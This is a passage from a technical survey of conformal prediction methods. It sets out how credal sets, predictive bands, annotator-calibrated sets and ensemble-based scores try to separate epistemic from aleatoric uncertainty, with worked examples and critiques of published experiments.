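The active learning results changed too. The new experiment, now labelled exploratory, uses separate calibration data, adds the forest's own probabilities to the comparison, and measures accuracy averaged over the 300 acquired labels. With the simplest score, the second-largest p-value did worse than entropy on all four datasets (76.0% against 78.9% on letters) and also worse than set size at a 1% error rate. With adaptive prediction sets, it beat entropy on all four by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and beat the highest probability on two datasets but lost to it on the other two. Chau and colleagues no longer assume that any of the rankings isolates epistemic uncertainty.

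None of the summaries could have isolated it, because the p-values, like the prediction sets, depend on the new input only through the network's output for that input, plus random numbers in some scores. The credal measures use the information in that output better than the set size at a single error rate does.

### One credal set for every house

Even that advantage disappears for numerical answers. With the common scores, the candidate prices for every house have the same list of p-values. Chau and colleagues derive the consequence for the credal set by replacing each price with its p-value, which puts all houses on a common scale of ranks. With 99 calibration houses, the scale has 100 values, and the credal set consists of all distributions that, for every k, give the lowest k values a total probability of at most k/100. On this scale, the credal set is therefore the same for every house.

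Any summary of the set on this scale is therefore constant. For example, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy of its members is 6.64 bits for both a terraced house in the middle of the data and a castle.

In the October version, Chau and colleagues correct their February conclusion that the credal sets were identical and that every measure based on them would therefore be constant. On the scale of prices, the credal set shifts with the predicted price, and with a divided score it also stretches in proportion to σ(x), the estimated difficulty of the house. A measure that uses distances between prices can therefore vary from house to house. This variation comes from σ(x), which the user supplied, and whether it reflects noise or missing knowledge depends on what σ(x) estimates.

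The theorem requires that at every input some candidate answer fits at least as well as the best-fitting calibration example. This condition holds for the plain and the divided score, but it can fail when the model outputs a whole probability density and the score is low where the density is high. If the model gives a very flat density at an unfamiliar input, every candidate there may score worse than the best calibration examples, and the list of p-values is then shorter than elsewhere.

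### The thickness of predictive bands

Conformal predictive systems, another conformal method for numerical answers, yield a set of distributions that does respond to a lack of data. For every number y, a system gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the answer is at most y. The limits form a band when plotted against y, and the band is guaranteed to contain at least one calibrated forecast, meaning roughly that the forecast's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, interpret the thickness of the band, the upper limit minus the lower, as epistemic uncertainty. They credit the idea to Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025).

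The version that sorts inputs into groups is the easiest to follow. Suppose the new input's group contains k calibration examples, and m of them have answers of at most y. The new answer may or may not be at most y as well. Counting it both ways gives the limits

m/(k + 1) and (m + 1)/(k + 1),

so the thickness is 1/(k + 1) at every y.

If each coin is its own group, this separates the two coins. For the coin with 500 heads in a thousand tosses, the probability of heads lies between 0.4995 and 0.5005. For the untossed coin, it lies between 0 and 1. Noise does not affect the thickness, because the formula uses only the number of tosses.

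Model error doesn't affect the thickness of the band either. For a group of 1,000 calibration houses whose prices the model gets badly wrong, the band is 0.001 thick, because there are plenty of data on how wrong the model is for such houses on average. The calibrated forecast is wide instead. In the version that uses the plain errors of a fixed model, all calibration houses form a single group, so every new house gets a band of the same thickness, 1/(n + 1). The noisy world and the noiseless world with a bad model, which gave the same intervals, also give the same thickness. The bands therefore measure only the missing knowledge that comes from scarce calibration data.

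The thickness becomes more informative when new inputs differ from the calibration data and the user weights the examples to compensate. It then equals the new input's share of the total weight in its group. With 1,000 calibration points of average weight 1 in a single group and a new input of weight 111, the thickness is about 0.1, compared with 0.001 without weights. A slightly larger weight on the new input would make a weighted 90% prediction set infinite. Jonkers and Ziegel also allow for uncertain weights by putting an interval around each estimated weight and taking the widest band that any weights within the intervals can produce.

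In a simulation with five features, the bands narrowed as the data grew and widened as the new input moved away from the training data. Jonkers and Ziegel attribute the narrowing to better model fitting as well as better calibration. However, the training and calibration data grew together, and the formula uses only calibration data when the groups and weights are fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that a better model narrows the bands. At a 90% target, intervals from the unweighted bands covered 83% to 88% of the answers. Coverage was 91% to 94% with estimated weights and 95% to 97% when the bands allowed for uncertainty in the weights.

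They then applied the method to designing virus shells that carry genes into cells in gene therapy. A network trained on about 7.5 million sequences predicted which shells would assemble properly, and a design procedure favoured sequences with high predictions, which are unlike typical sequences in the data. With 10,000 calibration sequences, the unweighted bands again gave too little coverage, and weighting restored it to about 90% or slightly more. Under the strongest selection the bands became much thicker, because few of the 10,000 sequences resembled the designed ones.

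## 2023–2025: calibrated sets of distributions from data with many annotators

Credal sets built from ordinary p-values never shrink to a fair coin's true distribution, because each calibration example has only one label and even a perfect prediction scores 0.5. In 2023, researchers began to calibrate on first-order data, usually the vote shares of many annotators. They aim for credal sets that contain the true label distribution, instead of sets that contain the true label.

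If the score is the distance between the predicted and the true distribution, a perfect prediction for a fair coin scores 0. The threshold then depends only on model error, not on noise in the outcome, so the size of the set can reflect ignorance of the distribution.

### What a majority vote hides

In many datasets, each label is the most common answer from several people. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* that conformal prediction then guarantees coverage only of that most common answer. Suppose that seven of ten doctors call every rash in a dataset eczema, that the other three call it psoriasis, and that a network outputs exactly these probabilities. The majority label is always eczema, so every calibration score is 0.3 and every prediction set is {eczema}. These sets always contain the majority label, but if the doctors'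 shares are the true probabilities, they contain the true label only 70% of the time.

Stutz and colleagues found the same problem in 1,949 real dermatology cases with 419 possible conditions. They calibrated for 73% coverage, using the condition the dermatologists considered most likely as each case's label. The sets contained that condition 73% of the time, but on average they held only 62% of the probability in the dermatologists' combined opinions.

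They fix this by drawing one label at random from the opinions on each calibration example. In the rash example, 30% of the drawn labels are psoriasis, which scores 0.7. For 90% coverage, the threshold rises to 0.7 and the sets become {eczema, psoriasis}. On the real cases, average coverage of the opinions rose to the 73% target, and the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

With one draw per example, the usual guarantee holds, but the result varies with the random draws. Several draws per example reduce this variation, but copies of the same photograph are not exchangeable with a new one. Stutz and colleagues treat each round of draws as a separate calibration and average the resulting p-values. An average of dependent p-values is valid only after doubling, so the proven coverage falls to 1 − 2α, or 80% at α = 0.1. In their experiments coverage stayed close to 1 − α, and they can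 guarantee nearly that much if they set aside part of the calibration data. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) guarantees the full 1 − α by using e-values instead of p-values.

### Plausibility regions

Label sets from this method still grow with noise, as they must if they are to contain a random label. Stutz and colleagues also proposed a set of distributions. Let g(x) be the network's output for the input x, and let λ be a candidate label distribution. The score of λ is the average score of the labels under λ:

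s(x, λ) = Σₖ λₖ(1 − gₖ(x)) = 1 − Σₖ λₖgₖ(x).

The user computes this score for each calibration example and its vote shares, sets the threshold in the usual way, and keeps every λ whose score for the new input is at or below it. Stutz and colleagues call the resulting set a plausibility region. If the examples and their distributions are exchangeable, the same ranking argument as for labels shows that the region contains the new input's distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

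This score still contains noise. If the network outputs (0.5, 0.5), every λ has a score of 0.5, so the region contains either all distributions or none. For a dataset of fair coins and a perfect network, the threshold is 0.5 and the region contains all distributions. It has the right coverage, but it is as wide as it would be for a coin with no data.

Stutz and colleagues turn a region into a set of labels by including each label that is the most probable under at least one distribution in the region. They find the region by checking a grid of candidate distributions, which would take far too much computation for 419 conditions, so they grouped the conditions into low, medium and high risk. The regions met their 78% target, but the label sets held 2.29 of the three risk levels on average, which gives a doctor little guidance.

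### Credal sets from distances

Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, use scores that measure how far a distribution is from the prediction. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network g that outputs a label distribution. The training data may have ordinary labels.
2. For each calibration example xᵢ with a known label distribution λᵢ, compute the distance d(λᵢ, g(xᵢ)).
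3. Set the threshold q from these distances, as in split conformal prediction.
4. For a new input x, return every distribution λ with d(λ, g(x)) ≤ q.

If the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, the returned set contains the new input's label distribution with probability at least 1 − α, for any choice of network and distance.

A simple choice is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. With two labels, it is the absolute difference between the probabilities they give the first label. With a threshold of 0.2, if the network gives the first label a probability of 0.5, the set contains every distribution that gives it between 0.3 and 0.7. If the network gives it 0.95, the range is 0.75 to 1, because a probability can't exceed 1.

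The radius of 0.2 is the same at every input, although the network may be nearly perfect on some inputs and badly wrong on others. Suppose its distributions are exactly right on 80% of inputs and off by 0.4 on the other 20%. At 90% coverage the threshold is 0.4, so every prediction of 0.5 gets the range from 0.1 to 0.9, whether or not it is right. If the network is off by 0.4 on only 5% of inputs, the threshold is 0, and every set is a single distribution, which is wrong on those 5%. Noise no longer affects the threshold, but it is still set across all inputs together, as it was with ordinary labels, so this score doesn't show on which inputs the network lacks knowledge.

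Even with equal radii, the sets differ in size, because some of them run into the edge of the range of possible probabilities. Two natural measures of size then disagree about which input is the more uncertain one:

| Prediction | Credal set | Width | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.88 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 | 0 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |

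The noisier input has more epistemic uncertainty when it is measured by the width of the set. Javanmardi and colleagues instead use the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, which gives the confident prediction almost seven times as much epistemic uncertainty as the noisier one. Neither difference comes from knowledge about the inputs, since both sets have the same threshold. Javanmardi and colleagues observe the same pattern in their experiments, where only inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty had low epistemic uncertainty under total variation and two other distances.

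They also tried dividing the distance by the prediction's entropy plus a small constant, because the scores in one of their datasets varied more where that entropy was high. With a constant of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.2, the prediction of 0.5 gets the range from 0.28 to 0.72, and the prediction of 0.95 gets 0.87 to 1. The radius now varies, but it follows the network's estimate of the noise, so the division helps to the extent that noisy inputs are also the ones the network gets wrong.

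### Scores from second-order predictors

A second-order predictor can give two inputs with the same average prediction different sets. Javanmardi and colleagues train a network to output a Dirichlet distribution, a common type of distribution over label distributions. With two labels, it is a curve over the possible probabilities of the first label, like the curves that described beliefs about the two coins. The score is one minus the relative likelihood:

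s(x, λ) = 1 − P(λ | x) / (highest value of P(· | x)),

where P(λ | x) is the height of the curve at λ. With a threshold of 0.8, the set contains every λ at which the curve is at least a fifth as high as at its peak.

If the curves represent the Bayesian's beliefs about the two coins, the sets are again 0.47 to 0.53 for the coin tossed a thousand times and 0 to 1 for the untossed coin. A total-variation score with a threshold of 0.2 would give both coins the same set, 0.3 to 0.7, because the average prediction is 0.5 for both.

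The sets are therefore informative only if the curves are informative. As with estimated quantiles, one threshold for all inputs can't correct a curve that is too narrow at only one input. The network learns the curves by fitting them to the vote shares in its training data, so the curve's width is an extrapolation at an input unlike any in that data. Second-order predictors are also harder to train. When trained on ordinary labels, they typically give biased estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which is one reason Javanmardi and colleagues want distributions in the training data too.

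### Results on sentences and photographs

The main test used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Javanmardi and colleagues split the pairs at random ten times, each time using 500 for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest for training. For all five scores they tried, average coverage of the annotators' distributions met or exceeded the targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

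They measured a set's size as the share of all possible distributions that it contains, using a grid of 19,969 distributions. At 80% coverage, they report these sizes for three sentence pairs:

| Score | Woman drinking from a glass: "is drinking water" | Busy streets: "people are screaming" | Photo of a snowboarder in midair: a garbled paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
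| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Plausibility region | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Relative likelihood (second-order) | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Only the second-order score allows set size to differ much between the pairs. Its sets differ by a factor of eight, while those from the first three scores, which are distances from the prediction, differ fairly little. Three pairs are too few to show whether the large set belongs to the pair the network understood least.

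The second dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10 with about 51 human judgments each. Javanmardi and colleagues used a network trained on ordinary labels and kept the human judgments for calibration and testing. On one photograph the network strongly favoured "cat", while people were almost evenly split between cat and dog. The distributions in its predicted set had a wide range of entropies, which Javanmardi and colleagues interpreted as epistemic uncertainty captured by the method. But with a score based on distance, any photograph with the same network output would get the same set, even if everyone agreed on its label.

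A simulation gives clearer evidence that the sets respond to missing knowledge. Javanmardi and colleagues trained a network on 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and calibrated it each time on the same 1,000 examples with known distributions. With 10 training examples, the credal sets were large for all three inputs they examined. By 100 examples the sets had shrunk considerably, even for an input whose three labels were almost equally probable. A credal set made from ordinary p-values would have stayed large for that input. The sets shrank because the threshold fell, and the same threshold applies to every input, so the shrinking reflects what the network has learned on average.

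### Smaller sets of labels

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) return to the plausibility regions in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, noting that Stutz and colleagues had left much of this material out of the published version of their paper. They prove that each region is closed and convex, which makes it a credal set. The regions are convex because the score is a weighted average, so any mixture of two distributions that meet the threshold also meets it. Total variation balls around a prediction are convex too.

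Caprio and colleagues use this to find smaller sets of labels. Stutz and colleagues had proposed taking the most probable labels under each distribution in the region until their probabilities reach 1 − δ, then returning every label taken at least once. Caprio and colleagues instead return the smallest set of labels that has probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the region. This set is never larger, because the set from the older rule also meets that requirement. Suppose the region consists of the distributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) over labels A, B and C, along with their mixtures, and δ = 0.2. The older rule takes A and B from the first distribution and A and C from the second, so it returns all three labels. But {A, B} has probability at least 0.8 under every distribution in the region, so two labels are enough.

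Both kinds of set contain the true label with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), because the region contains the true distribution with probability 1 − α, and the labels in the set then have a total probability of at least 1 − δ under that distribution. With α = δ = 0.05 this is 90.25%. Caprio and colleagues tested both on simulated data, on the dermatology cases grouped by risk and on three classes of CIFAR-10H. Coverage was above the target for both, and the new sets were smaller in most settings. They attribute the few settings where the new sets were larger to the grid of candidate distributions. For a fixed overall target, a larger α and a smaller δ usually gave smaller sets.

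Caprio and colleagues also use the lowest and highest entropy in each region to split its uncertainty into noise and missing knowledge. For two dermatology cases, the noise was 0 and the missing knowledge was 1.09 and 0.99 bits. They conclude that all of the uncertainty in these cases comes from missing knowledge, because more data might show that "medium risk" is certain.

However, this split has the same flaw as the one for credal sets from p-values. The distribution with the lowest score gives the network's top label a probability of 1. Every non-empty region contains that distribution, so the measured noise is always zero. Javanmardi and colleagues had warned that regions built with this score tend to include such extreme distributions and may not represent the two kinds of uncertainty reliably.

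A correction to the paper concerns upper probabilities. Suppose a region gives an event, such as "low or medium risk", an upper probability of at most δ. The chance that this happens and the event still occurs can exceed δ, because the region can miss the true distribution with probability up to α. The corrected bound on that chance is δ + (1 − δ)α, or 9.75% when δ and α are both 5%.

### The cost in annotations

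The guarantee covers the distributions in the calibration data, and real calibration data hold vote shares, which differ from the true probabilities by chance. Suppose every photograph is a fair toss-up between cat and dog, and the network outputs exactly (0.5, 0.5) for each. With the true distributions, the credal set would be the single point 0.5. With vote shares, a total-variation score, 90% coverage and plenty of photographs, the set depends on the number of votes:

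| Votes per photograph | 90% threshold | Credal set for the probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

With one vote per photograph, the votes are ordinary labels, and the set for a coin known to be fair again contains every distribution because of outcome noise. In a simulation with three classes, Javanmardi and colleagues found that the total-variation set for one input contained every distribution when each example had one label, and 6% of distributions when each had 100. More examples would not have helped, because the missing data are further labels for the same example. For ChaosNLI, 100 votes on each of the 500 calibration pairs come to 50,000 judgments.

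Javanmardi and colleagues expect that sets calibrated on noisy vote shares will usually also contain the true distribution, since a good network should be closer to the truth than to the votes. In their simulations this held in almost every setting, even with a single vote. To guarantee coverage of the true distribution, they assume that replacing the vote shares with it changes the score by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ, at every input. The user then calibrates at the stricter error rate (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and adds ε to the threshold.

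With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stricter rate is 5.3%. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common among vote shares that meet the threshold than among all vote shares. Without that assumption, the safe rate is α − δ, or 5%, which is only slightly lower. The value of ε matters far more. For two labels and total variation, ε is about 0.1 with 100 votes per item and about 0.5 with five. Adding 0.5 to a threshold of 0.2 widens the set around a prediction of 0.5 to the full range from 0 to 1.

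More votes can't correct a mistake that the annotators share, such as labeling marmots as squirrels. A network that accurately predicts such votes gets a narrow credal set around the wrong distribution. Stutz and colleagues calibrate on dermatologists' opinions because establishing a patient's actual condition would often take invasive and expensive tests. A narrow set there means that the network can predict those opinions, but it may still be wrong about the disease.

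## 2024–2026: scores that widen intervals where the model has little data

Vote shares are expensive to collect, and datasets with numerical answers rarely contain repeated measurements at the same input. Other methods therefore use data with one answer per input and are meant to widen prediction intervals where the model has little data. Papadopoulos and colleagues did this earlier by scaling the score with the distance to the nearest training examples. The newer methods use a second model, usually an ensemble or a Bayesian model, to estimate the uncertainty due to missing knowledge.

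### An estimate of ignorance in the score

Let e(x) estimate how far off the model f̂ may be at the input x. The user fixes e before calibration. A simple way to use it is the score

s(x, y) = |y − f̂(x)| − e(x),

which gives the interval f̂(x) ± (q + e(x)), where q is the usual threshold. Average coverage holds however bad e is.

In the earlier example, the noise is standard normal and the model is off by 10 on 5% of inputs. The user wants 90% coverage.

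| Estimate e(x) | Threshold q | Coverage where the model is off by 10 | Coverage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 1.94 | 0% | 94.7% |
| 10 at the bad inputs, 0 elsewhere | 1.63 | 94.9% | 89.7% |
| 10 at a different 5% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 1.91 | 0% | 94.7% |

Average coverage is 90% in every row. With a correct estimate, the intervals are wide at the bad inputs and slightly narrower than before at the others. With a wrong estimate, the intervals are very wide where the model is perfect and still miss every answer at the bad inputs. Calibration can't detect the mistake because it checks only the overall share of answers covered.

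### Following the spread of an ensemble

Conformalized quantile regression corrects its two estimated quantiles by the same amount at every input. Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, argue that the correction should instead depend on the error in the quantile estimates, because the gap between the quantiles already accounts for noise. An earlier variant scaled the correction by the width of this gap, but its intervals were no smaller on average. Rossellini and colleagues suspect this was because the correction depended on the noise level. In a medical study, for example, patients from a poorly represented group may have a narrow range of outcomes, so the variant's correction would be smallest where the estimates are least reliable.

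Their scaled version uses an ensemble of quantile estimates, for instance from models trained on different subsets of the data. Let g_low(x) and g_high(x) be the standard deviations of the ensemble's low and high estimates at x. The interval is

[q_low(x) − t·g_low(x), q_high(x) + t·g_high(x)],

with t from calibration. Suppose the estimated quantiles are $200,000 and $260,000 for both a terraced house and a castle, but the standard deviations are $2,000 for the house and $20,000 for the castle. If t is 1.5, the interval is $197,000 to $263,000 for the house and $170,000 to $290,000 for the castle.

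Their percentile version sorts the ensemble's low and high estimates and uses calibration to choose t, which sets how far into each sorted list to go. With 100 estimates and t = 90, the interval runs from the 11th smallest low estimate to the 90th smallest high estimate. The more the estimates disagree, the wider the interval.

Rossellini and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 data points, with x between 0 and 1 and an average answer of sin(1/x³) at each x. This curve goes through about 140 waves between x = 0.1 and x = 0.2, so no model could learn it there from so few points. Near 0 the noise was low and data were scarce. The researchers deliberately used a neural network that overfitted, and treated its predictions after each round of training as the ensemble. Over 150 repetitions, ordinary conformalized quantile regression covered far too few answers near 0 and too many elsewhere, while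 both new versions kept coverage close to 90% at all values of x.

The results on real data are harder to interpret. Rossellini and colleagues used random forests on nine datasets, including house prices, concrete strength and blood counts from images. All methods had coverage between 89% and 91%. With answers rescaled to an average size of 1, the intervals had an average width of 1.30 with both the ordinary method and the scaled version, and 1.15 with the percentile version. The percentile version also did best on seven of the nine datasets by interval score, which at 90% coverage is the width plus 20 times the distance by which an answer falls outside the interval. However, it takes quantiles within each tree, while the other methods pool the trees first, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to how it handles missing knowledge.

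The scaled version made little difference because the forests already covered nearly 90% of answers before calibration, which left t close to zero. If the original quantiles are too cautious, t is negative and the formula perversely narrows the interval most where the ensemble disagrees most. With t = −0.5, the castle's interval would shrink by $20,000 and the terraced house's by only $2,000.

### A Bayesian model of the score

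Cabezas and colleagues propose EPICSCORE, which can start from any existing score s. It models how large that score tends to be at each input, in four steps:

1. Train the model and fix the score s.
2. Split the calibration data in two. On the first part, D, fit a Bayesian model for the distribution of s at each input.
3. Average this distribution over all plausible values of the Bayesian model's parameters θ, which gives F(s | x, D) = ∫ F(s | x, θ) f(θ | D) dθ.
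4. Use s′(x, y) = F(s(x, y) | x, D) as the new score, and compute its threshold t on the second part of the calibration data.

The new score is the share of scores at x that are no larger than s under the Bayesian model. When s is the plain distance, the interval is f̂(x) ± F⁻¹(t | x, D), where F⁻¹ turns a share back into a distance. If the Bayesian model is right, t is close to 0.9 and the interval at each input is just wide enough to contain about 90% of the errors there.

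Averaging over θ widens the interval where data are scarce. Suppose the model's errors at a familiar input are normal with a standard deviation known to be 2. The 90% distance is then 3.29. At an unfamiliar input, the data don't determine whether the standard deviation is 1 or 3, and the Bayesian model assigns each a probability of one half. The 90% distance there is 3.85. It would also be 3.85 at an input where the noise is known to have a standard deviation of 1 half the time and 3 the other half, so the interval's width reflects missing knowledge but doesn't distinguish it from noise.

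Average coverage holds as usual. Cabezas and colleagues also prove asymptotic conditional coverage, meaning that coverage at each input approaches 1 − α as the calibration data grow. This requires independent draws from one distribution and uniform convergence of F(s | x, D) to the true distribution of the score over all scores and inputs. The second condition is demanding because the Bayesian model must be able to represent the true distribution and learn it even at rare inputs. Once it has done so, no ignorance about the score distribution remains. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether, with limited data, the intervals are wide enough in regions with few observations.

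The evidence for the gap between 7 and 8 is a plotted example, in which a version of EPICSCORE built on Bayesian regression trees widened the intervals. Two older methods that adapt to the local size of errors did not, because they had too few data points in the gap and underestimated the errors.

Cabezas and colleagues then ran 50 random splits of each of 13 datasets at 90% coverage. On house prices, with a neural network as the base model, the average results were:

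| Method | Interval width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | $401,000 | $757,000 |
| Distance divided by estimated error | $398,000 | $586,000 |
| EPICSCORE, neural-network version | $404,000 | $555,000 |

The widths are almost the same overall, so EPICSCORE's better score comes from widening intervals in more useful places. But dividing by an estimated error, which isn't designed to measure missing knowledge, achieves most of the improvement. The same version of EPICSCORE was best or statistically tied for best on 12 of the 13 datasets.

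In a second comparison, which used boosted trees to estimate quantiles, Rossellini and colleagues' percentile version had the worst interval score on 12 of the 13 datasets. These included concrete strength and house prices, where it had beaten the ordinary method in the paper that introduced it. A likely reason is that Cabezas and colleagues used shallow trees and a very low learning rate, which tends to produce a stable model that underfits. Rossellini and colleagues had cautioned that their methods suit models with high variance and low bias, because an ensemble's spread measures only variance.

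For labels, EPICSCORE reduces to adaptive prediction sets computed from label probabilities averaged over the plausible models. The average is the same for the fair coin and the untossed one, but averaging can help with unfamiliar images, where plausible models favour different labels and their average is spread out. Cabezas and colleagues tested another form, which treats the score as continuous, with 80% sets on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. When they grouped the sets by size, coverage in the worst group was 73% for EPICSCORE and 55% for ordinary adaptive sets. Both methods gave larger sets to the 150 most unusual photographs than to the 150 most typical ones, and the difference was greater with EPICSCORE.

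### Separate factors for noise and ignorance

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, estimate noise and ignorance separately and let the data decide how to weight them. Their interval is

[f̂(x) − γ₁a_low(x) − γ₂e_low(x), f̂(x) + γ₁a_high(x) + γ₂e_high(x)].

The noise terms a come from quantile regression on the residuals, the differences between the answers and the predictions. The ignorance terms e come from an ensemble, usually made by refitting the best of several model types on 100 resampled versions of the training data. They measure how far the ensemble's low and high quantiles lie from its median prediction, f̂(x).

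One coverage requirement can't determine two factors, so Azizi and colleagues try over 4,000 values of the ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁. For each λ, they find the smallest γ₁ that reaches the target coverage. They then keep the λ with the lowest quantile loss, a measure equivalent to the interval score. Suppose the noise estimate is $20,000 for both houses, while the ensemble's spread is $2,000 for the terraced house and $30,000 for the castle. With γ₁ = 1 and λ = 2, the intervals are ±$24,000 for the terraced house and ±$80,000 for the castle.

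In simulations with 5,000 points and constant noise, Azizi and colleagues measured coverage at increasing distances from the centre of the data. Intervals from the noise estimate alone covered too few answers at the edges, where data were scarce. Intervals from the ensemble alone covered slightly too few in the centre and were much too wide at the edges. Combining the two kept coverage close to the 90% target throughout.

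On 17 real datasets at 95% coverage, intervals from the ensemble alone were on average 17.5% wider than the combined ones, and those from conformalized quantile regression were 28.3% wider. Intervals from quantile regression on the residuals, with no ignorance term, were only 3% wider, so most of the gain over conformalized quantile regression came from a better estimate of noise. Leaving out the ignorance term had a larger effect on quantile loss, which rose by 9.4%. The combination also beat both versions of Rossellini and colleagues' method on 14 datasets. In one of ten runs on an energy-efficiency dataset, the percentile version of that method returned intervals of infinite width.

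The main experiments chose λ and calibrated γ₁ on the same data, so the usual guarantee doesn't strictly apply, though coverage was close to the target. Azizi and colleagues prove average coverage for a modified variant and also report tests with separate calibration data.

The two factors might tell a user why an interval is wide. Azizi and colleagues checked this on house sales in Ames, Iowa, by removing features, which should increase noise, and by removing training data, which should increase ignorance:

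| Data | λ | γ₁ | Calibrated ignorance relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| All 80 features | 14.45 | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| All features, 50% of the training data | 17.97 | 0.09 | 14 |
| All features, 20% of the training data | 100 | 0.01 | 250 |

The ratio moves in the right direction each time, but its size is hard to believe. In the last row, noise makes up less than half a per cent of the interval, and λ is at the upper limit of the values tried. Residuals on training data tend to be too small, especially when there is little data, so the noise estimate may have become useless and been replaced by the ensemble's spread. Azizi and colleagues treat this kind of compensation as a strength, which it is for coverage. But it also means the factors reflect which estimate predicts errors better, as well as how much noise and ignorance there is.

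### Calibrating on nearby points

Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *ConformaDecompose*, keep the score unchanged and measure how much an interval narrows when calibration uses only points similar to the new input. They cluster the calibration points by their features, predictions and estimated difficulty. Starting with the cluster least like the new input, they reduce each cluster's weight almost to zero, recompute the interval, and keep the change unless the interval widens. They call W₀ − W_min reducible, where W₀ is the original width and W_min is the smallest width reached.

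For a seven-year-old used car listed at about $40,300, the interval width fell from $4,855 to $4,545, or 6.4%, mostly because very old cars with high mileage no longer affected the threshold. The reduction varied with the number of clusters, and was 2.7% with two, 6.4% with four, 23.2% with six and 18.8% with eight.

The method can label part of an interval's width "reducible" even when more training data would not narrow the interval. In the earlier example, the model is perfect and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at half of the inputs and 3 at the other half. The plain threshold is 3.85 everywhere, but calibrating on nearby points gives 1.645 at a low-noise input. The method would therefore label 57% of the width reducible there, although there is nothing left to learn. At a high-noise input, local calibration would widen the interval, so the method would reject the wider interval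 and report no reducible part.

Accepting only changes that don't widen the interval also selects for thresholds that are low by chance. On four datasets, the narrowed intervals covered 85% to 87% of answers, below the 90% target. Yapicioglu and colleagues use these intervals only for explanation and claim no coverage guarantee for them. To support the method, they show that the reducible width correlates with σ(x), an estimate of the model's instability, at above 0.9 in most cases. But the interval's width is 2σ(x) times the threshold, so the reducible width contains σ(x) as a factor. The reducible share of the width doesn't contain this factor, and its correlation with σ(x) ranged from −0.60 to 0.90.

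Local calibration can also provide a real guarantee when data from the relevant conditions are available. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, Marques and Berenson (2024) apply it to robots whose model of their own movement may be wrong in a new environment, such as a slippery surface. They divide the possible situations and actions into cells and calibrate each cell on movements recorded in the new environment. Coverage then holds in every cell, however wrong the model is. The method needs calibration data from the same conditions the model had not learned, and each cell's calibration factor still combines noise with model error.

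### Mistakes that all the models share

An ensemble's spread shows how much the predictions depend on the particular training data. If every member makes the same mistake, the spread is small. Suppose we fit straight lines to a curve, using 100 resampled versions of a large dataset. The lines nearly coincide, even where the curve is far from all of them. More data brings the lines closer together, but the error remains.

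The intervals still have the right average coverage in this case, because calibration makes up for the misses. The methods differ in where they put the extra width. The scaled version of Rossellini and colleagues' method multiplies a small spread by a large t, so the extra width follows small accidental differences among the lines. EPICSCORE can learn from the first part of the calibration data that scores are large in some regions, and widen the intervals there. CLEAR's quantile regression on residuals can also pick up the misfit, but CLEAR then counts it as noise. A user relying on CLEAR's two terms would conclude that nothing could narrow the interval, although a curved model would do so.

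Inputs far from the data pose a different problem, because the second model's behavior there depends on how it is built. Each tree in a random forest predicts a constant beyond its last training point, so the trees' disagreement stops growing as inputs move farther away. A Bayesian model's uncertainty far from the data depends largely on its prior. *CREDO* (2026), which builds its intervals from credal sets, warns that a Bayesian model may extrapolate confidently where data are sparse.

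Coverage in sparse regions is also hard to check outside simulations. The real-data tests split each dataset at random, so few test points lie far from the training data. Interval scores averaged over all test points therefore mostly reflect performance near the training data, where noise usually matters more than missing knowledge.

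## 2025–2026: prediction sets computed from credal sets

Methods that widen intervals with an ensemble usually reduce the ensemble to a few numbers per input, such as a standard deviation. When predicting labels, a user can keep more of the ensemble's information by using a credal set, which consists of the members' label distributions and all mixtures of them. Javanmardi and colleagues derived a rule in 2025 for turning this credal set into a set of labels, and presented it at a conference on uncertainty in AI in August 2026.

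### Two requirements and a linear programme

Suppose the credal set contains the true label distribution, but nobody knows which member it is. Javanmardi and colleagues require the prediction set to reach the target coverage under every member. They also require that the prediction set never grows when the credal set shrinks to a subset that still contains the true distribution, because the smaller credal set represents less ignorance.

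Their rule includes labels at random. Label k enters the set with probability bₖ, independently of the others, so the expected number of labels is the sum of the bₖ. If the true distribution is p, the set contains the true label with probability b·p = b₁p₁ + … + b_K p_K, where K is the number of labels. The rule chooses the probabilities that

minimise b₁ + … + b_K, subject to b·π ≥ 1 − α at every corner π of the credal set.

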